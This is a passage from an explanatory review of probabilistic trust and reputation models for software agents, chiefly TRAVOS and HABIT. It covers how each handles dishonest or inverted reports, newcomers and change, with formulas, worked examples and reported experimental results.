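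In *A Probabilistic Model for Trust and Reputation* (2010), Vogiatzis, MacGillivray and Chli compared TRAVOS with their own model, which treats a provider's quality as a hidden quantity that may drift and estimates the rate of drift from the outcomes. When the provider's quality was constant, the two models gave almost the same results over 500 interactions. They then simulated a provider that gave bad service for the first half of the run and good service for the second. Their model adjusted after a period of uncertainty, but TRAVOS could not, because it gives old failures as much weight as new successes.

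Vogiatzis and colleagues also compared how the two models handle reports, using 100 constant providers and 100 sources. When 95 or 65 per cent of the sources were honest, both models soon produced good estimates. When only 35 or 5 per cent were honest, TRAVOS made larger errors than the other model. In a variant where every source was honest some of the time, both models failed when only about 5 per cent of reports were honest.

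This second comparison is harder to interpret. The new model assumes that a dishonest report is a random number unrelated to the truth, and Vogiatzis and colleagues define the test's dishonest sources by the same model, so the data probably fitted its assumptions. Their sources send a single number, while TRAVOS needs counts of successes and failures, and they do not explain how they converted one to the other.

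Taylor and colleagues, including Nathan Griffiths, who wrote the earlier cooperation models with Luck, tested the discounting method from TRAVOS as one component of a larger framework. Their marketplace had 20 trusters and 100 trustees. In each of 250 rounds, every truster asked ten sources for reports and then chose one of ten available trustees. The researchers measured utility, the average quality of the outcomes the trusters obtained. Choosing at random gave a utility of about 0.5.

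| Evidence used by the truster | All sources honest | Half invert their ratings | Half report at random | Half slander some trustees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own experience only | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Own experience and undiscounted reports | 1.28 | 0.68 | 1.04 | 1.33 |
| Own experience and reports discounted as in TRAVOS | 1.29 | 0.80 | 1.14 | 1.32 |
| Own experience and reports reinterpreted as in HABIT | 1.04 | 1.08 | 0.97 | 1.07 |

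The standard errors are between 0.02 and 0.03. Discounting did no harm when all the sources were honest, and it helped somewhat when half of them reported at random or inverted their ratings. HABIT and an earlier model, BLADE, did far better than discounting against inverted ratings by translating the reports. The slanderers told the truth about half the trustees and lowered their ratings of the rest. Discounting made no difference against them, but they did no measurable harm to trusters that believed them.

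The gains were probably modest partly because agents did not stay long. Each had a 5 per cent chance of leaving in every round, so a truster lasted about 20 rounds on average and had few outcomes with which to check its sources. The component may also differ from the original TRAVOS. Taylor and colleagues' general formula multiplies a report's counts by a weight, whereas TRAVOS adjusts the mean and standard deviation to limit the influence of very large reports.

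Wang and colleagues criticise TRAVOS but did not test it. Their experiments compare several other methods of updating trust with their own, which automatically adjusts how quickly it forgets old ratings. On ratings of five Amazon sellers, their method had an average prediction error of 0.34, compared with 0.35 for the best fixed rate of forgetting. These results don't directly show how well TRAVOS would work on real ratings.

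### Limits of the model itself

Some of TRAVOS's weaknesses come from its assumptions, so more realistic tests would not remove them. The model assumes that trustees never change and treats every outcome as either a success or a failure. In a test without discounting, where all the sources were honest and the truster believed them, Taylor and colleagues found that using graded ratings instead of binary ones raised the truster's utility from 1.28 to 1.46.

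TRAVOS also assumes that all interactions in a record involve similar obligations. Teacy and colleagues recommend assessing a trustee separately for each kind of service, since an agent may be reliable at one and not at another, but this leaves less evidence for each assessment. In Taylor and colleagues' marketplace, a truster that used TRAVOS's discounting with honest sources had a utility of 1.29 when there was one kind of job. With ten kinds, its utility fell to 0.71, and giving more weight to experience from similar jobs raised it only to 0.76.

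A truster can't easily check the assumption that reports are independent. Several sources may pass on the same agent's experience, and the truster can't detect this from their past accuracy, because each may have an excellent record.

A truster can check a source only by dealing with trustees the source has reported on, which risks real failures. One interaction can test every source that reported on that trustee, but it adds only one outcome to each source's record, in one bin. Early outcomes can also mislead. Suppose an honest source reports 0.7 for a provider that succeeds 70 per cent of the time. There is a 9 per cent chance that the truster's first two interactions with that provider both fail. If they do, ρ falls to 0.06 and the truster almost ignores the source's next report in that bin. Taylor and colleagues describe this as a general problem with reputation systems, in which a truster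 may discount useful reports because they disagree with its own unreliable experience.

### Citations and later use

Vogiatzis and colleagues ran TRAVOS as a baseline to beat, as did Haghpanah and desJardins. Taylor and colleagues reused its discounting as a component, while Wang and colleagues discuss it only as earlier work. Taylor and colleagues also wrongly say that TRAVOS ignores interactions older than a cut-off; the 2006 article counts old and new interactions equally.

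*Σ-Mem* (2026) proposes a way for a group of agents built on large language models to remember how reliable each member is. It cites TRAVOS as background, alongside two other early trust models, FIRE and REGRET. According to *Σ-Mem*, this line of work established trust as a signal for coordinating agents, but mostly relied on statistics or rules applied to predefined categories of interaction.

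## What did the authors change in HABIT, and did it work better?

If a source inverts every report, a truster that knows this can reverse the reports and learn as much as it would from an honest source. TRAVOS can only learn to ignore such a source, which protects the truster but leaves it no better informed. Teacy, Luck and colleagues (2012) raise this objection to discounting in general in *An Efficient and Versatile Approach to Trust and Reputation*. It also applies to an honest but harsh customer who gives three stars whenever the truster would give five. They add that TRAVOS uses rules of thumb to calculate and apply source accuracy, so probability theory does not guarantee how well it will perform.

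Their alternative is HABIT (Hierarchical And Bayesian Inferred Trust), which learns how a source's reports relate to the truster's own experience, even if the relation is inverse. Teacy, Jennings and colleagues published the first version in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Trust Model based on Reputation and Group Behaviour* (2008). The 2012 paper gives the formulas in full and adds tests on real data.

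### TRAVOS-C: errors as noise

Teacy developed TRAVOS-C, which came between TRAVOS and HABIT, in his 2006 thesis. The C stands for continuous, because the truster records each outcome as a number, such as a delivery time in days. A source reports how many outcomes it saw, their mean and their variance. TRAVOS-C treats these reports as true outcomes plus random noise, and estimates the noise by comparing the source's reports with the truster's own experience of the same trustees. If a source adds two days to every delivery time, the truster can learn to subtract them.

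Teacy illustrates HABIT's advantage over TRAVOS with the example of Bob, who says he received an orange whenever Alice gives him an apple. But the version of HABIT that Teacy built corrects only a constant error. If a source reports nine days for a courier that takes one, and one day for a courier that takes nine, its errors are +8 and −8. These average zero, so there is no constant error to subtract.

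TRAVOS-C also uses evidence about similar agents, such as providers with the same streaming technology, to infer how a trustee will behave. If the known members of a group behave alike, the truster expects a new member to behave like them. If their behaviour varies widely, the truster gives group membership little weight in its estimate.

In simulations, estimates based on an almost noise-free source became nearly as accurate as those based on the same number of direct observations. But a source that invented its reports could mislead the truster by claiming many more observations than the truster had made itself, and HABIT doesn't limit how many a source can claim. TRAVOS had guarded against such inflated reports.

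### HABIT's two levels

HABIT does not assume that a report is the truth plus noise, or that a trustee treats everyone alike. It works in three steps:

1. For every trustee, the truster estimates separately how the trustee behaves towards each observer. An observer is either the truster itself or a source, and the estimate for a source uses only the outcomes that source reported.
2. The truster compares these estimates across all the trustees it knows and learns how they vary together.
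3. For a new trustee, the truster takes what the sources report, applies the relation it has learned, and adds any experience of its own.

In the paper, θ(i→j) denotes the parameters of trustee j's behaviour towards observer i. If an outcome is either a success or a failure, θ is a success rate. HABIT assumes that each trustee's full set of θ values is drawn at random from the same distribution, with parameters φ. The truster estimates φ from the trustees it knows. If trustees with a low θ for the source tend to have a high θ for the truster, an unfavourable report from the source raises the trust value.

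Because HABIT learns the relation, observers don't have to record the same things. One user of a search engine might record response times while another counts relevant results. A truster can also treat its own experience of a different service as if it came from another observer.

When an interaction has a limited number of possible outcomes, such as one to five stars, the separate estimates use Dirichlet distributions, which extend the beta distribution to more than two outcomes. The estimated probability of an outcome is (α + n) / (the sum of α + n over all outcomes), where n is how often the observer has seen that outcome and α is its starting count. With two outcomes and starting counts of 1, this is the trust value from TRAVOS. The truster then multiplies each outcome's probability by what that outcome is worth to it, and adds the results to get the expected utility of an interaction.

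### The exact version

For discrete outcomes, Teacy and colleagues derive an exact formula by using a Dirichlet process to model how the estimates vary together. In effect, every known trustee becomes a template for the new one. With two outcomes, the formula amounts to a weighted average:

trust value = (c₀w₀m₀ + w₁m₁ + … + wₙmₙ) / (c₀w₀ + w₁ + … + wₙ)

- m₀ is the trust value based only on the truster's own experience of the new trustee, or 0.5 if it has none.
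- mⱼ is the trust value after pooling that experience with the truster's experience of known trustee j.
- wⱼ measures how well the evidence about the new trustee matches the evidence about trustee j, and w₀ how well it fits a trustee unlike any known one.
- c₀ is a constant, chosen in advance, for how readily the truster expects a new kind of trustee.

Suppose the truster has never dealt with the new trustee. One source reports s successes and f failures for the new trustee, and earlier reported sⱼ successes and fⱼ failures for trustee j. Then wⱼ = B(sⱼ + s + 1, fⱼ + f + 1) / B(sⱼ + 1, fⱼ + 1), and w₀ = B(s + 1, f + 1). B(x, y) is the beta function, the area under t^(x−1) × (1−t)^(y−1) between 0 and 1.

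In an example that is not from the papers, a source that inverts its reports gives one success and nine failures for a new trustee, and c₀ is 1.

| Template | Truster's experience | Source's report | Share of weight | Trust value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known trustee 1 | 9 successes, 1 failure | 1 success, 9 failures | 75% | 0.83 |
| Known trustee 2 | 1 success, 9 failures | 9 successes, 1 failure | 0.1% | 0.17 |
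| Unlike either | None | None | 25% | 0.50 |

The weighted average is 0.75. A truster that accepted the source's report would estimate 0.17, and one that used TRAVOS would ignore the report and stay at 0.5. With ten known trustees of each kind, HABIT's estimate rises to 0.82.

The exact version has a weakness when the truster knows a few trustees very well. Suppose every count in the table were 100 times larger, and the source reported 200 successes and 800 failures for the new trustee. The curves would be so narrow that this reported success rate of 20 per cent would no longer match the 10 per cent reported for trustee 1, and trustee 1 would get less than a millionth of the weight. The trust value would fall back to 0.5, although the obvious guess is a success rate of about 80 per cent. Teacy and colleagues acknowledge that reports may have little influence in such cases, even when they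 are informative.

### When HABIT needs sampling

A Gaussian version of HABIT avoids this problem by fitting a multivariate normal distribution to the known trustees' parameters. This is much like drawing a straight line through points, so with enough known trustees the truster can use reports of 10 and 90 per cent to work out what a report of 20 per cent implies. But it can represent only straight-line relations and has no exact formula.

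The truster instead estimates the expected utility by Monte Carlo sampling, which averages the results of many random draws. In each repetition, it draws a plausible θ for each pair of observer and known trustee, and for each source's view of the new trustee. It uses these to draw a plausible φ, then draws a θ for its own dealings with the new trustee, and then an outcome, whose utility it records.

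According to Teacy and colleagues, 30 to 100 independent draws are usually enough. If the truster has some experience of the new trustee, independent draws are hard to obtain, and the method may need hundreds of draws. The computation in the exact version grows only with the number of trustees multiplied by the number of observers.

### Newcomers and changed identities

HABIT can also estimate trust in a trustee that nobody has dealt with. With no evidence about the newcomer, every weight in the exact formula equals 1, so the trust value is close to the average for known trustees. If 20 known trustees each succeeded once in ten interactions, a newcomer gets 0.18. If ten of those trustees instead succeeded nine times each, the newcomer gets 0.5. TRAVOS gives 0.5 in both cases.

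Newcomers include whitewashers, agents that take a new identity to escape a bad record. An earlier proposal gave every newcomer the lowest possible rating, which removed the incentive to start again but punished honest newcomers. Teacy and colleagues suggest grouping agents with few recorded interactions together and learning how that group behaves. The 2008 paper grouped them by time in the system. The more whitewashers there are, the less the truster expects of any newcomer, and the less an agent gains by changing its identity.

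Honest newcomers are still trusted less because of the whitewashers among them, but only in proportion to the number of whitewashers. The truster also has to interact with some newcomers to learn how they behave, and it needs a trustworthy record of how many interactions each agent has had. Teacy and colleagues did not simulate whitewashing, and their experiments used one group of trustees at a time.

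### The comparison with BLADE

The benchmark for HABIT was BLADE, which Regan, Poupart and Cohen (2006) introduced in *Bayesian Reputation Modeling in E-Marketplaces Sensitive to Subjectivity, Deception and Change*. Like HABIT, BLADE learns how to interpret each source instead of discounting it, and Teacy and colleagues regard it as the only earlier model that could make full use of reports from consistent liars. BLADE works only with discrete outcomes.

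In the simulations, each truster had to estimate the expected utility of dealing with a test trustee it had never met. It had its own observations of other trustees, called training trustees, and in most experiments it also had reports from a single source. Teacy and colleagues compared BLADE with the exact version of HABIT and two Gaussian versions. One Gaussian version started with no assumption about the source, and the other, sceptical version started with the assumption that reports were uninformative. A fifth truster ignored all evidence. Most experiments had 300 to 2,000 runs.

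Whenever the training trustees behaved alike, HABIT with no reports did better than the truster that ignored all evidence. BLADE did not, because it does not use one trustee's behaviour to predict another's.

Next, Teacy and colleagues provided an entirely accurate source, which reported 54 observations of the test trustee, and varied the number of training trustees from 1 to 250. All three versions of HABIT did at least as well as BLADE, and clearly better as the evidence grew. In the best case across the simulations, HABIT's mean absolute error was about half of BLADE's.

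Teacy and colleagues attribute the gap to what the two models compare. BLADE models the relationship between individual outcomes seen by the source and those seen by the truster, although the two never observe the same interaction. If a trustee succeeds half the time, BLADE treats its outcomes as random noise even when the source reports them perfectly. HABIT compares success rates, so an accurate report that a trustee is erratic is as informative as an accurate report that it is reliable.

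When half of the reported observations were random, BLADE did no better than the truster that ignored all evidence. HABIT still improved, but it needed more data and its error stayed higher than with an accurate source.

HABIT's advantage was smallest when data were scarce, because BLADE generally needed less evidence to reach its best accuracy. In a test where every report was random, the source claimed 148 observations of the test trustee, and the truster had seen each training trustee only seven times. With few training trustees, the Gaussian version of HABIT that made no assumption about the source found relations that did not exist and did worse than the truster that ignored everything. The sceptical version avoided this mistake, but it had learned more slowly from the accurate source.

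### No direct test against TRAVOS

Teacy and colleagues never compared HABIT with TRAVOS because, they explain, TRAVOS accepts only two outcomes and their simulations used more. They expect a discounting model to eventually discard every report in the half-random test, though it might learn faster than HABIT from a perfect source. HABIT also works with two outcomes, so they could have run the comparison that way, and they list it as future work.

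Their experiments also never included a source that inverted its reports, the case that best illustrates their criticism of discounting. The marketplace simulation by Taylor and colleagues partly fills this gap. In it, HABIT's method did better than discounting when half the sources inverted their ratings, but worse when all of them were honest.

### Real web servers

For the 2012 paper, Teacy and colleagues also tested HABIT on the response times of 50 news web servers around the world. Four computers requested a page from every server once a minute over the same three to four days, giving 5,186 measurements for each pair of computer and server. One computer at the University of Southampton represented the truster. Two others on the same network were nearby sources, and a fourth, on a rural connection in Ireland, was a remote source.

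The truster had to predict the response time of a server it had not used, after 10 or 50 observations of each training server. The Gaussian version predicted best with reports from a nearby source, less well with reports from a remote source in Ireland, and least well from the behaviour of other servers alone. With nearby reports its error was close to zero, because response times varied little and the Southampton computers shared a network. The Gaussian version needed at least five training servers to use any data. The exact version did better with the remote source, but with a nearby source it needed many more servers to approach the Gaussian version's accuracy.

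These results show that HABIT can handle continuous outcomes from a real system. They provide little evidence of how it compares with other trust models, since the only benchmark was a truster that ignored all the data. Teacy and colleagues left BLADE out because it would have required dividing response times into arbitrary categories. The sources were also honest, so the data did not test how well HABIT handles lying.

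### What HABIT needs from its environment

HABIT can interpret a source's reports only if the truster and the source have both dealt with enough of the same trustees. Even a thousand interactions with one shared trustee can't show whether the source inverts its reports or just had a different experience with that trustee. In a large market where agents rarely share partners, a truster may never have enough trustees in common with a source.

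HABIT also assumes that the relation between reports and experience is the same for every trustee in a group. A source that is honest about most providers but falsely praises its partner breaks this assumption, and the truster will treat the false praise like the honest reports.

The versions of HABIT that Teacy and colleagues tested assume that behaviour stays the same over time, so inverting a liar's reports is risky. If the source in the worked example became honest, its report of one success and nine failures would be true, but HABIT would still give the trustee 0.75, while TRAVOS would stay at 0.5. Teacy and colleagues suggest adding standard models of change, such as hidden Markov models, to the separate estimates for each observer. They think that judging sources on their latest opinions of each trustee is often sufficient. They also plan to model more flexibly how the estimates vary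 together, and to take account of circumstances such as a product's price or the time of year.
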